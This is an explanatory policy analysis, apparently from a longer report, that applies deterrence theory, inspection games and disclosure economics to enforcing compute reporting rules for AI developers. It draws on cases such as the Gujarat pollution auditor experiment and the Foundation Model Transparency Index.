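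The authority also needs time to act. If stopping a six-month run takes two months from discovery, the authority has to discover it in the first four months, and the chance of discovering it in time falls from 45 to 33 per cent. If the authority took as long as in the Megaspeed case, about 17 months from site check to sanction, it could never stop a six-month run.

The timing of detection also determines whether the gain is kept or lost. Suppose a run is worth $100 million and the authority has a 70 per cent chance of catching it. If detection always comes before the run ends, a penalty of $43 million is enough to offset the expected gain from concealment. If there is a 45 per cent chance of detection before the run ends and a 25 per cent chance afterwards, the penalty has to be $79 million. If detection always comes too late to stop the run, the penalty has to be $143 million.

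A penalty also deters less when it is delayed. Eide points out that the gains from crime often come immediately and the punishment later. If each year of delay reduces a fine's value to the company by 20 per cent, a €600 million fine due in three years is equivalent to €307 million today. The required chance of detection, p, for an EU developer that keeps its gain then doubles to about 16 per cent.

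### What companies believe and who decides

Becker says that his approach doesn't assume "perfect knowledge" or lightning-fast calculation, and Eide describes the p in Becker's equation as the offender's own estimate. Deterrence depends on that estimate, not on the true p. If the EU developer believes p is 5 per cent when it is really 19, it will conceal, even though the expected fine of about €115 million exceeds the €50 million gain. It will report honestly if it believes p is 19 per cent, even if the true figure is 5. A secret surveillance method can therefore catch offenders without deterring those who haven't heard of it.

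If companies underestimate the chance of detection, p, an authority can correct them by publishing the cases it wins, though details of how it won would help others hide. It has more to lose from publicity if companies already overestimate p. In the field experiment on shell companies, mentioning legal penalties didn't make firms ask for more documents, which gives some reason for caution.

A related objection is that people don't weigh probabilities the way the theory assumes. Eide cites laboratory experiments in which they didn't, including one with choices about burglaries. When he reworked several models of crime with a different rule for weighing probabilities, higher penalties and higher chances of detection still had effects in the same direction. This supports the theory's predictions about direction more than any exact threshold, such as 8.3 per cent.

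The person in a company who decides to conceal a run may not pay the fine. A manager, for example, might earn a $2 million bonus from the hidden run while shareholders pay. The manager would then compare the bonus with the risk of dismissal or prison, and the company's G/F would be irrelevant to the decision. The New York proposal to have a senior officer certify the filings would make lying personally riskier.

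Many people also obey rules because they think it is right. Eide counts guilt over breaking a norm as one of the drawbacks of crime, so a company whose staff would refuse to sign a false report may be honest even when p is close to zero. The deterrence condition is therefore most useful for identifying companies whose expected penalty is too small to make them report honestly without such scruples.

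### Penalties that an actor cannot pay

A fine deters only up to the amount the offender can pay. Polinsky and Shavell show that if the harm divided by the chance of detection is more than the offender owns, even the largest collectable fine deters too little. A front company with $2 million in the bank has little reason to fear a $600 million fine, especially if its parent has already received a $50 million gain.

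A law can avoid this by making the parent company liable or demanding a deposit before a cluster starts operating. The authority could also seize the chips. At $30,000 each, 10,000 H100s are worth $300 million, but a bank that financed them may have a prior claim. Prison is another option. Polinsky and Shavell argue that the state should add it only after setting the fine as high as the offender can pay, because prisons are expensive while a fine only transfers money. That order makes sense for ordinary companies, but it is less useful when the managers live in a country that won't extradite them.

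### Strategic gains and rival states

A developer might expect a hidden run to give it control of a market worth €100 billion. Even if detection took away that gain, a €600 million fine would deter the developer only if p were at least 99.4 per cent. A government that expects a decisive military advantage may not measure its gain in money or care about fines, and no court could easily collect a fine from it.

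The same reasoning can apply when the penalty is strategic. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival states that have agreed to pause frontier AI development. If one secretly continues and the other finds out in time, the other restarts its own programme and the race resumes, so the penalty is the loss of the agreement's benefits. In the paper's example, each state's payoff is 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks the agreement and the other doesn't respond in time, and 1.0 in an open race.

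A state can gain 3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7 by cheating and stands to lose 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 if caught. Using G / (G + F), the chance of detection p needed to deter cheating is 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or about 32 per cent. Gan expresses this chance in terms of the response window, the time the other state has before a secret advance succeeds. With a 12-month window, 32 per cent corresponds to discovering cheating once every 31 months on average, which is far from perfect surveillance.

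Detection deters cheating only if the threat to restart is credible. In Gan's example, a state that discovers cheating gets 1.0 from restarting and 0.6 from continuing to wait, so it restarts. If an open race were dangerous enough, the state would do better to keep waiting even after discovering the cheating, and detection would not deter a rival that knew this.

The response window also shrinks during a pause, because both states' stocks of chips keep growing. The state that is behind could catch up in 12 months if it started cheating on the first day, but in 5.7 months if it started two years later. The rate of discovery needed to deter cheating roughly doubles over that time, and so does the cost of monitoring. In Gan's example, after 18.9 months monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either state. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8.

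Gan chose the payoffs as illustrations, so neither 32 per cent nor 18.9 months is an estimate for any real pair of countries. The model assumes there are no false alarms. It also treats being overtaken as decisive, although in Gan's simulation the state that was ahead still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. Even when monitoring is good enough, an open race remains a stable outcome, because neither state wants to pause alone.

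Deterring a state is also a weaker aim than stopping it. At the 32 per cent threshold, cheating brings no gain on average, but a state that cheats anyway has a 68 per cent chance of success. To reduce that chance to 10 per cent with a 12-month window, the states would need about six times as much monitoring, more than three times the most that either would pay for in Gan's example.

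## How often to audit, and whether the auditor reports honestly

The deterrence condition treats the chance of detection as a fixed number that a company reacts to. In practice, an authority chooses how many reports to audit, and each audit takes money and staff that it could use elsewhere. Companies try to guess how often the authority audits, while the authority tries to guess how often they lie. Economists call this an inspection game. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces such models to 1960s arms control research and surveys later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental control.

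### The inspection game

A company files a report that is either true or false, and the authority decides whether to audit it. An audit costs the authority c. It exposes a false report with probability d, which here covers all four steps from finding the lie to imposing the sanction. An undetected lie does harm that the authority values at B, so a successful audit is worth B. As before, G is the company's gain from lying and F is the penalty. A company that is caught loses G and also incurs F.

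The table shows the average results in millions of dollars for G = 50, F = 150, d = 0.8, c = 2 and B = 50.

| | The company reports honestly | The company lies |
|---|---|---|
| The authority audits | Company 0, authority −2 | Company −110, authority −12 |
| The authority does not audit | Company 0, authority 0 | Company 50, authority −50 |

In every cell, one side would do better by changing its choice. If the company is honest, the authority saves money by not auditing. If the authority doesn't audit, the company gains by lying. Auditing then becomes worthwhile, and if the authority audits, honesty is again the company's better choice. In the only equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour, both are unpredictable.

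If the authority audits a share *a* of reports, a liar is caught with probability *ad*. By the deterrence condition, lying brings no average profit when *ad* = G / (G + F), so the equilibrium audit rate is

*a* = G / (d(G + F)) = 50 / (0.8 × 200) = 31 per cent.

If a share *q* of reports is false, an audit brings the authority *q*dB on average and costs c. It breaks even when

*q* = c / (dB) = 2 / (0.8 × 50) = 5 per cent.

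The authority would audit more if over 5 per cent of reports were false, because each extra audit would pay for itself. If fewer were false, it would audit less, and lying would become profitable.

The formulas don't apply when audits are too unreliable or too expensive. With these values of G and F, if d is below 25 per cent, lying is profitable even when the authority audits every report. If an audit costs more than dB, the authority never audits, so every company lies.

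### Why a higher fine does not reduce lying

If a legislature doubles the penalty to $300 million, the equilibrium audit rate falls from 31 to 18 per cent, but the share of false reports stays at 5 per cent because F doesn't appear in the formula for *q*. The heavier fine makes companies more honest at first. Audits then uncover too few false reports to justify their cost, so the authority cuts them until lying is as profitable as it was before.

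With the higher fine and the new audit rate, 4.3 per cent of all reports are false and undetected, up from 3.8 per cent at the old rate. The authority spends less on audits but suffers more harm, and its average loss per report remains $2.5 million.

Better or cheaper audits reduce false reporting. Halving the cost of an audit to $1 million halves the share of false reports to 2.5 per cent. Raising d from 0.8 to 1 lowers that share to 4 per cent and the audit rate to 25 per cent. Technical work on checking chips and workloads can therefore reduce false reporting where tougher penalties would not.

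Auditing honest companies may also have costs beyond the audit itself, such as complaints and disrupted work. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes such a cost in a very similar game, in which one AI model answers questions and another decides whether to check the answers. If each audit of an honest company costs the authority an extra $3 million, *q* becomes (2 + 3) / (40 + 3), or about 12 per cent. An authority that fears antagonising honest companies will audit less readily, and companies can take advantage of that.

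The result also depends on who benefits from the fine. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses audits that check whether AI companies have deleted personal data from their models. It assumes that the auditor counts fines as revenue, so a higher fine leads to more audits. If the authority in the example kept the $150 million, a successful audit would be worth $200 million to it and only 1.25 per cent of reports would be false. Doubling the fine would then lower the share to 0.7 per cent.

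Real authorities and companies may never settle at these rates. Agarwal and colleagues note that the two sides in their game do not, in general, move towards the equilibrium as they learn. Enforcement could instead cycle, with authorities cutting audits after several honest years and restoring them after a scandal.

### Publishing the audit rate

The 5 per cent of false reports disappears if the authority can commit itself to an audit rate in advance. If it publishes a rate of 32 per cent and companies believe it, lying loses money on average, so a company that cares only about its average profit reports honestly. The authority then spends $0.64 million per report on audits and suffers no harm from lies, whereas before it lost $2.5 million.

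Game theorists call this inspector leadership. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves for a general game of this type that the best rate to announce equals the equilibrium rate without an announcement, which is 31 per cent here. At exactly that rate the company is indifferent between lying and honesty, so in practice an authority would announce a slightly higher one. The announcement changes the company's behaviour because the authority can no longer respond to honesty by auditing less. A higher fine also becomes useful again, because doubling it lets the authority announce a rate of just over 18 per cent without the company going back to lying.

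This advantage is fairly general. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that a player who can commit to a random strategy does at least as well as in any equilibrium of the game without commitment. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) allows for false alarms and still finds that, under reasonable assumptions, announcing the inspection procedure leads to compliance. Lin and colleagues prove that disclosed audits are more cost-effective than undisclosed ones in their model, and in their simulations disclosure leaves both the auditor and the AI company better off.

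The authority may find it difficult to keep auditing at the rate it published. Once every company reports honestly, each $2 million audit finds nothing, and a finance ministry will probably ask why the authority still does them. If companies expect the authority to give in, the published rate has no effect. A law could fix the minimum number of audits and set aside the money for them. To show that it picks companies at random, the authority could publish a numbered list of reports after the filing deadline and let the next national lottery draw decide which to audit. It should publish the audit rate early but name the companies it will audit only after they have filed.

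The authority must also prefer honest reports to successful prosecutions. An auditor that earned $50 million for each lie it exposed, and bore none of the harm, would do best to announce an audit rate just below 31 per cent. Every company would then lie, and the auditor would earn nearly $12 million per report. This is a serious objection to funding an audit office from fines, even though fines give it a reason to audit.

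A published rate also works better than a visible quota. Von Stengel analyses an inspector with a limited number of inspections, which the company can count as they happen. With one inspection for four quarters, a penalty of three times the gain from cheating and an inspection that always detects cheating, his formula gives a 1/7 chance of inspection in the first quarter. If the inspection is still unused, the chance rises to 1/6 in the second quarter, 1/5 in the third and 1 in the last. A company that knows this schedule complies until the inspection happens and cheats afterwards. There is a 43 per cent chance that the inspection happens before the last quarter, which leaves the company free to cheat in the remaining quarters.

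The authority could instead give each company a 25 per cent chance of inspection every quarter, regardless of when it was last inspected. Each company would still be inspected once a year on average, but one inspected in January would be as likely as any other to be inspected in April, and cheating would never be profitable on average. With 100 companies, the authority could do this on a fixed budget of 25 inspections a quarter, provided it is willing to inspect some companies twice in a row.

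### Random and targeted audits

Auditing every company at the same rate wastes money if some gain much less from lying than others. Suppose 20 operators of large clusters would each gain $50 million and 80 smaller ones $10 million, with the same penalty of $150 million. To deter lying, the authority must audit 31 per cent of the large operators but only 10 / (0.8 × 160), or about 8 per cent, of the small ones. That takes 12 or 13 audits per cycle, compared with 31 if it audited everyone at the higher rate.

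This kind of targeting works because an operator can't easily change the size of its known fleet. Targeting by suspicion is riskier. If an authority spent its whole budget on companies whose reports contradict the chip sellers' records, a company that bought its chips from smugglers would show no contradiction and could lie without fear of an audit. The authority should follow up contradictions, but it should also randomly audit reports that look clean, often enough to deter a company that knows how to avoid suspicion. Random audits also let the authority estimate how common lying is. If 100 random audits expose four lies and d is 0.8, about five of the 100 reports were probably false.

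Economists have a more systematic way to decide which reports to check. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), Robert Townsend considered an investor who finances a business but can't see its profits without paying for a check. An owner who is never checked will always claim that profits were too low to pay, but the cost of checking every time would use up the investor's return. If checks can't be random, the best contract requires the owner to pay a fixed sum, and the investor checks only when the owner claims to be unable to pay it. This resembles an ordinary loan, where the lender examines the accounts after a default. If checks can be random, checking only some of those claims can cost even less.

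A company that claims to be below a compute reporting threshold is like an owner who claims low profits. If 30 of 100 companies say they are below the threshold and the other 70 accept all the duties, an authority concerned only with size can limit its audits to the 30. If it audits 31 per cent of them, it carries out nine or ten audits. The saving is smaller if companies above the threshold have a reason to lie about something else, such as who controls the cluster. Townsend's contract also requires the investor to commit to auditing, because an investor who trusts the owner to tell the truth would rather skip the check when the owner reports a bad year.

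The authority also has to decide how thorough each audit should be. In the model of Lin and colleagues, the auditor runs several independent tests, and worse violations are easier to detect. If the fine is 100 times the cost of a test, an auditor that wants to maximise fines minus costs should run about 35 tests when each has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the violation, but only about five when each has a 63 per cent chance. When the chance per test is below 1 per cent, it should run none. Such an auditor will therefore ignore the smallest violations. That may be acceptable when a chip count is slightly understated, but not when a small share of the work on a very large cluster is undeclared.

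### Repeated audits and past offenders

A company that has to repeat a lie in every report is more likely to be caught over time. If the authority audits 40 per cent of reports and an audit detects a lie with probability d = 0.8, the chance of detection is 32 per cent per cycle and 1 − 0.68³, or 69 per cent, over three cycles.

A lower audit rate may then be enough. If the $50 million is a single gain from a lasting lie, and the company loses it if caught in any of the three cycles, the authority needs only a 25 per cent chance of catching the lie over the three cycles combined. It can achieve this by auditing 11 per cent of reports per cycle. If each new lie brings another $50 million and the company keeps its earlier gains, the authority needs to audit 31 per cent of reports in every cycle.

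The calculation also assumes that each audit is an independent chance to expose a lie. Some lies may rest on forged records that no audit would expose. If this is true of a fifth of lies and audits always expose the rest, d is still 0.8, but the chance of detection over three cycles falls to 63 per cent and can never exceed 80 per cent. Changing the auditor or method would help avoid repeating the same failure. Long cycles also delay detection. A New York developer renews its ownership statement every two years, so if officials audited only at filing, the third audit would come four years after the first.

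Repeated audits also let an authority treat companies according to their record. Winston Harrington proposed such a scheme in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988) to explain why many American factories obeyed pollution rules although fines were rare and small. The regulator divides companies into a lenient group with few inspections and a strict group with many. A company that breaks the rules while in the lenient group moves to the strict one, where good behaviour gives it a chance to return.

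This can work even when the law caps the penalty below what a company gains by lying. Suppose a lie earns a company $50 million per cycle, which it keeps even if caught, and the maximum penalty is $40 million. Even a perfect audit of every report would leave the company a profit of $10 million per lie. Now suppose the authority audits 10 per cent of reports in the lenient group and all reports in the strict group. Each cycle, a company in the strict group has a 10 per cent chance of returning to the lenient group if it reports honestly, and no chance if it lies.

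If the company values money received a cycle later at 10 per cent less, the chance of returning to the lenient group is worth about $15 million to it, more than the $10 million it would gain from another lie. It therefore reports honestly in the strict group and lies in the lenient one. Over time it spends half its cycles in each group, so half of its reports are true. If the authority audited every report but ignored the company's record, none would be true. The scheme makes reports more honest despite a weak penalty, but only by tolerating lies in the lenient group.

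Rewarding a clean record with lenient treatment would probably work less well for AI companies than for factories. A company that expects to gain everything it wants from one hidden training run won't care about lenient treatment afterwards. A small operator could also dissolve itself and start again under a new name with a clean record, unless the authority attached the record to the beneficial owners.

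### Auditors whom polluters chose and paid

All these calculations assume that the auditor reports what it finds. If an auditor finds 80 per cent of lies but reports only half of them to the authority, d falls to 40 per cent, and the audit rate in the first example has to double to 62.5 per cent. If it reports less than 31 per cent of the lies it finds, d falls below the minimum of 25 per cent, and even auditing every report no longer deters anyone.

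The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from an experiment with industrial plants in India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996 the state of Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to have outside auditors measure their emissions three times a year. The plants chose and paid the auditors. An auditor could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

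The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half of the plants, they changed the system in four ways:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year.
3. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these repeat measurements back-checks.
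4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how well their readings agreed with the back-checks.

The other plants kept the old system, and the researchers had some of their readings back-checked too. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Auditors also placed 73 per cent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 per cent in the back-checks. The back-checks showed that auditors had made up many of the numbers, which could have led a regulator with no other figures to think that plants were carefully staying just within the law.

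Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants assigned to them under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. The improvement was incomplete, because auditors under the new system still placed 39 per cent of plants just below the particulate limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

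The plants then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower than at the other plants. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The estimate depends partly on a few extreme readings in the comparison group, and capping these lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

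Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The regulator did use such penalties, and had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants in the year before the experiment. Honest audits raise the chance of detection, but they can change behaviour only if a sanction follows. In New York, an honest auditor who found an undisclosed shareholder might therefore achieve little while the penalty is $1,000 a day.

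The experiment can't show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the new system received all of them. There is some evidence about individual changes. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, and auditors who had recently been back-checked became more accurate even at plants under the old system. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other, because higher pay without back-checks would leave room for secret payments, and back-checks alone would leave auditors with a reason to please the plants that hire them.

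### Auditors for AI developers

AI developers would have the same influence over their auditors if they chose and paid them, whether voluntarily or to meet a legal duty such as the one Illinois will impose from 2028. The deterrence condition applies to the auditor as well. Suppose a clean report secures $5 million in future fees, and a back-check exposes a false audit with probability 0.8. If exposed, the auditor would lose those fees and another $20 million in business. The authority then has to back-check 5 / (0.8 × 25), or 25 per cent of audits. If the authority assigns and pays auditors itself, so that pleasing the developer is worth only $1 million, about 6 per cent is enough.

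Bribes are a harder problem, because a developer facing a $150 million penalty could offer an auditor far more than any fee. A $50 million bribe would raise the required back-check rate to 89 per cent, so nearly every audit would have to be done twice. Prison terms for those involved, or rewards for employees who report the bribe, would probably be cheaper.

In a scheme modeled on Gujarat's, developers would pay into a fund, perhaps in proportion to their compute. The authority would choose an auditor at random from an approved list and pay a fee that covers the full cost of the audit. A second team would repeat a random sample of the checks. The authority should pay auditors for agreeing with the second team rather than for the number of violations they find, since paying per violation would reward false accusations. Where developers still hire their own auditors, the authority should also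 check prices, because an audit that costs less than the measurements it requires probably didn't include them.

The scheme would be harder to run in the AI industry than in Gujarat, which had more than 30 audit firms to choose from. If only three firms can audit a frontier developer, assigning them at random does little to stop them from trying to please a client they will audit again, or from hoping for its consulting work. Using a second team to keep reports honest would also give more outsiders access to trade secrets.

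Timing also makes training runs hard to back-check. A plant that is polluting at the first inspection will usually still be polluting at the back-check ten days later, but a training run may be over by then, so the second team would have to work from the developer's saved records. A chip count is easier to repeat, as long as the second team arrives before the owner can move the chips.

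## Silence, voluntary disclosure and self-reporting

In most places, no law requires a company to report the size or use of its clusters, so an auditor may have no report to check. A company's silence can still be informative, because a company with good news usually wants to publish it. How much an outsider can infer from silence depends on the other reasons a company might have for keeping quiet.

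### The unravelling argument

In separate papers published in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that buyers should assume the worst of a seller who withholds information. Suppose five cloud companies can match 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 per cent of their capacity to customers whose owners they have identified, and that clients pay more for a higher share. If all five say nothing, clients assume the average, 50 per cent. The companies with 90 and 70 per cent then publish their figures. The average of the other three is 30, so the company with 50 publishes too. That leaves an average of 20, so the company with 30 publishes. Only the company with 10 per cent stays silent, and clients can still work out its figure.

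Economists call this process unravelling. It depends on five premises:

1. The audience knows that the company has the information.
2. The company can stay silent but can't get away with a lie.
3. Disclosure costs nothing.
4. The audience notices silence and draws the sceptical conclusion.
5. Everyone knows which figures the company would like to be able to publish.

Each premise is open to doubt when the information is about compute. If outsiders can't check a claim, the company with 10 per cent can claim 90, and honest companies gain little by publishing. Better verification therefore also helps voluntary disclosure, by making true claims believable. The fifth premise fails because developers have several audiences. A developer may want investors to think it has a lot of compute and regulators to think it has little, so outsiders can't tell from its silence whether the true figure is high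 or low.

### When disclosure has a cost

Robert Verrecchia dropped the third premise in a 1983 paper. In his model, publishing a figure costs the company something, for example because competitors learn from it. Suppose the values that companies could disclose are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that disclosure costs *c*. If every company below some value *t* stays silent, the audience puts a silent company at the average of that group, *t*/2. A company exactly at *t* gains as much from disclosure as from silence, so

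*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

At a cost of 0.1, every company below 0.2 therefore stays silent, and at 0.25, half of all companies do. At 0.5 or more, nobody discloses. The audience can still conclude that a silent company is below 2*c*, but it can't distinguish the worst companies from those that found disclosure too expensive.

### When there may be nothing to disclose

Ronald Dye dropped the first premise in 1985. In his model, only a share *q* of companies have the information, and the others can't prove that they lack it. An informed company with a bad figure can then pass for an uninformed one.

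With values again spread evenly from 0 to 1, suppose informed companies stay silent below *t*. The silent group consists of uninformed companies, whose average value is 0.5, and informed companies below *t*, whose average is *t*/2. A company at the threshold must do equally well either way, so *t* equals the average of the whole silent group:

*t* = ((1 − *q*) × 0.5 + *qt* × *t*/2) / ((1 − *q*) + *qt*).

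The solution is *t* = √(1 − *q*) / (1 + √(1 − *q*)).

| Companies that have the information | Informed companies stay silent below | Share of all companies that are silent | Share of silent companies that are withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

If half the companies are informed, most of the silent ones have nothing to disclose, but if 90 per cent are informed, about two-thirds of the silent ones are withholding something. A duty to keep records can increase the share of companies that are informed, and so make silence stronger evidence of withholding, even if nobody has to publish the records. The EU's documentation rules do this for training compute, because a provider that must keep the figure can't plausibly claim not to have it.

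Dye's model describes undeclared clusters better than declared ones, because a company without a hidden cluster can't easily prove that it has none.

### What developers publish about compute

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an academic project that scores AI companies on what they disclose. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about one flagship model from each company. Nine of the indicators concern compute: the amount used in the final training run, the amount including experiments, the length of the run, the hardware, the compute provider, the energy used, the water used, the carbon emitted, and how the company divides compute among its teams.

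| Compute score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 100% | IBM, Writer |
| 44% | DeepSeek |
| 22% | AI21 Labs, Meta |
| 11% | Alibaba, Amazon, Google, xAI |
| 0% | Anthropic, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI |

The 13 companies average 26 per cent, but IBM and Writer account for 18 of the 30 points awarded, and the other 11 average 12 per cent. Nine companies name their compute provider, the most useful indicator for finding out who operates a cluster. Only IBM and Writer disclose how much compute the final training run used. The index measures whether a company publishes a figure, so a false figure could earn the same point as a true one.

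The average compute score rose from 17 per cent in October 2023 to 51 per cent in May 2024, according to Tech Policy Press. Its later fall to 26 per cent is partly due to changes in the index, which now has stricter indicators and covers different companies. But some of the decline reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 that it had trained its model with 6 × 10²³ operations, 6 per cent of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but published no such figure in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that cooperation also fell, with 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74 per cent the year before.

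### Reasons for withholding

Companies' lack of information doesn't explain the low scores well. Wan and colleagues gave a company the point on several indicators if it said it lacked the information and named the supplier that had it. They made a similar allowance when a contract forbade disclosure. OpenAI prepared its own report under these rules and still scored zero on compute. Anthropic, Midjourney and Mistral didn't submit reports, so the researchers compiled reports for them from public sources and sent these to the companies for correction.

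Commercial cost is a better explanation. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies investing heavily in compute regard it as a competitive advantage and deliberately keep the details secret. They also found that developers disclose the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most. IBM says its model cost about $10 million in total, and Writer says its own cost $7 million to $8 million. Competitors at the frontier probably learn little of value from these figures, so the cost of disclosure, *c* in Verrecchia's model, is small for both companies.

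Anthropic and Google cited security as a reason for withholding information on some indicators, yet both described their measures against theft of their models, where the security objection might seem strongest. Security is a reasonable ground for withholding the exact location and layout of a cluster. It is a weaker ground for withholding the total number of operations in a finished training run, which would be of little use to someone planning a theft. Legal risk may also discourage disclosure, since figures on energy and emissions can expose a developer to claims over environmental harm.

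Companies that declined to take part gave other reasons. One said it wasn't an AI developer, another that its team was too busy, and a third that this kind of transparency didn't suit companies with business customers. The third reason is hard to accept, because the four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing training data, compute and other inputs.

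That gap probably exists because business customers ask more questions. The large developers seem to face less pressure. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all finished in the middle of the overall ranking, and Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one. If so, the fourth premise of unravelling fails as well, because the audience doesn't penalise silence enough to end it.

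Developers publish compute figures when it suits them. OpenAI, which scored zero for disclosing the compute behind its model, has disclosed its total capacity in gigawatts. It may want to look large to investors without telling competitors how it builds a particular model.

A developer's silence about training compute is therefore very weak evidence of wrongdoing. Suppose one developer in 100 is hiding a forbidden training run and would certainly stay silent. If 95 per cent of honest developers also stay silent, silence raises the probability that a developer is hiding a run from 1 per cent to only 1.05 per cent. If 10 per cent of honest developers stayed silent, the probability would rise to about 9 per cent. An authority would have to make disclosure normal before it could learn much from silence.

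### Confidential reports

Limiting who sees a report can encourage disclosure by reducing the harm it might do to the developer. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers give details of current and planned training runs, including compute, only to government. Information about risks, incidents and safety measures would also go to independent experts and other developers. A developer would receive the shared information only if it contributed its own.

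In Verrecchia's model, confidentiality lowers the cost of disclosure, *c*, and access to other developers' reports brings a benefit, *b*, that a silent company doesn't get, so the threshold falls to 2(*c* − *b*). If confidentiality reduces the cost from 0.25 to 0.15 and the shared information is worth 0.05, the share of companies that stay silent falls from 50 to 20 per cent. This assumes that the government judges silence as sceptically as investors or customers would.

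The proposal depends on the government keeping secrets. Kolt and colleagues require the receiving agency to have strong information security, technical competence, legal authority and independence, and they admit that governments would have to build much of this capacity. A single leak could raise every developer's estimate of *c*. The public would also learn less than it would from open disclosure, so customers and researchers couldn't help check the figures.

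### A lower fine for self-reporting

When a company has already broken a mandatory reporting rule, an authority can offer it a lower fine for coming forward. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell analysed this offer in 1994. A company that stays silent can expect to pay, on average, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. With a fine of $50 million and a 0.2 chance of detection, that is $10 million. If the authority fines companies that report themselves $9.9 million, a risk-neutral company saves $100,000 on average by reporting.

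The offer hardly weakens deterrence, because a company deciding whether to break the rule now expects to pay $9.9 million instead of $10 million. But the authority learns about far more violations. If 100 companies have broken the rule, the authority catches 20 of them without the offer and collects $1 billion. With the offer, all 100 report and pay $990 million in total, and the authority doesn't have to investigate any of them. Cautious companies would accept an even smaller discount. A company with $100 million of capital and the logarithmic preferences used earlier would pay up to $12.9 million to avoid a 20 per cent chance of losing $50 million.

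If the authority sets the reduced fine much lower, it encourages violations. With a reduced fine of $2 million, a company that gains $5 million from a hidden cluster would break the rule, report itself and keep $3 million. The authority also has to keep searching for silent companies after the reports come in. If it searches less and the chance of detection falls to 0.1, silence costs only $5 million on average and companies stop reporting.

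A single reduced fine works less well when companies differ in their chance of being detected. Suppose that chance is 0.3 for large sites and 0.1 for small ones, so the expected cost of staying silent is $15 million for a large site and $5 million for a small one. With a reduced fine of $9.9 million, only the large sites would report, and the authority was more likely to find those anyway. The reduced fine would also lower their expected cost of a violation by about a third. The authority could do better with a reduced fine that rises with the size of the cluster.

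These calculations assume that a company keeps its gain when it reports. That is realistic for a training run that has already paid off, but a company that reports a working cluster may have to shut it down. It then loses the gain G for certain, whereas a silent company loses it only if caught. The highest fine that still draws a report falls to

*p*F − (1 − *p*)G.

Suppose a company must give up its gain from a violation whether it reports itself or is caught. If the chance of detection (*p*) is 0.2, the fine when caught (F) is $50 million and the gain is $10 million, the company does better by self-reporting only if the reduced fine is below $2 million. If the gain is more than $12.5 million, the company stays silent even if the authority charges no fine for self-reporting. Self-reporting discounts are therefore more useful for learning about past violations than for stopping profitable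 ones.

### When more detection brings less disclosure

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, better detection always makes reporting more attractive because it raises the expected penalty for staying silent. That can change if reporting leads inspectors to something else the company has not reported. The company then has to compare its chance of being caught if it stays silent with its chance if it reports.

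Suppose a cloud company has an undeclared cluster containing chips that it bought through an unlicensed resale. The penalty for the resale is $50 million, and failing to report the cluster carries no penalty of its own. If the company declares the cluster, inspectors make a routine visit, which has a 0.2 chance of exposing the resale. If it stays silent, the authority has a 0.375 chance of finding the cluster. It would then investigate thoroughly, with a 0.8 chance of exposing the resale, so the overall chance of exposure is 0.375 × 0.8 = 0.3.

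| Policy | Caught after silence | Caught after reporting | Average gain from reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.3 | 0.2 | $5 million |
| More thorough visits to declared sites | 0.3 | 0.5 | −$10 million |
| Twice the chance of finding undeclared sites | 0.6 | 0.2 | $20 million |
| Both | 0.6 | 0.5 | $5 million |

More thorough site visits catch more violations among companies that report, but they also give a company a reason not to report. This is a practical risk because some of the most promising compute checks, such as re-running samples of work and recording traffic at the edge of a data centre, require the operator's cooperation and so apply mainly to declared sites. An authority that adopts these checks without improving its search for undeclared sites may have better evidence about fewer clusters.

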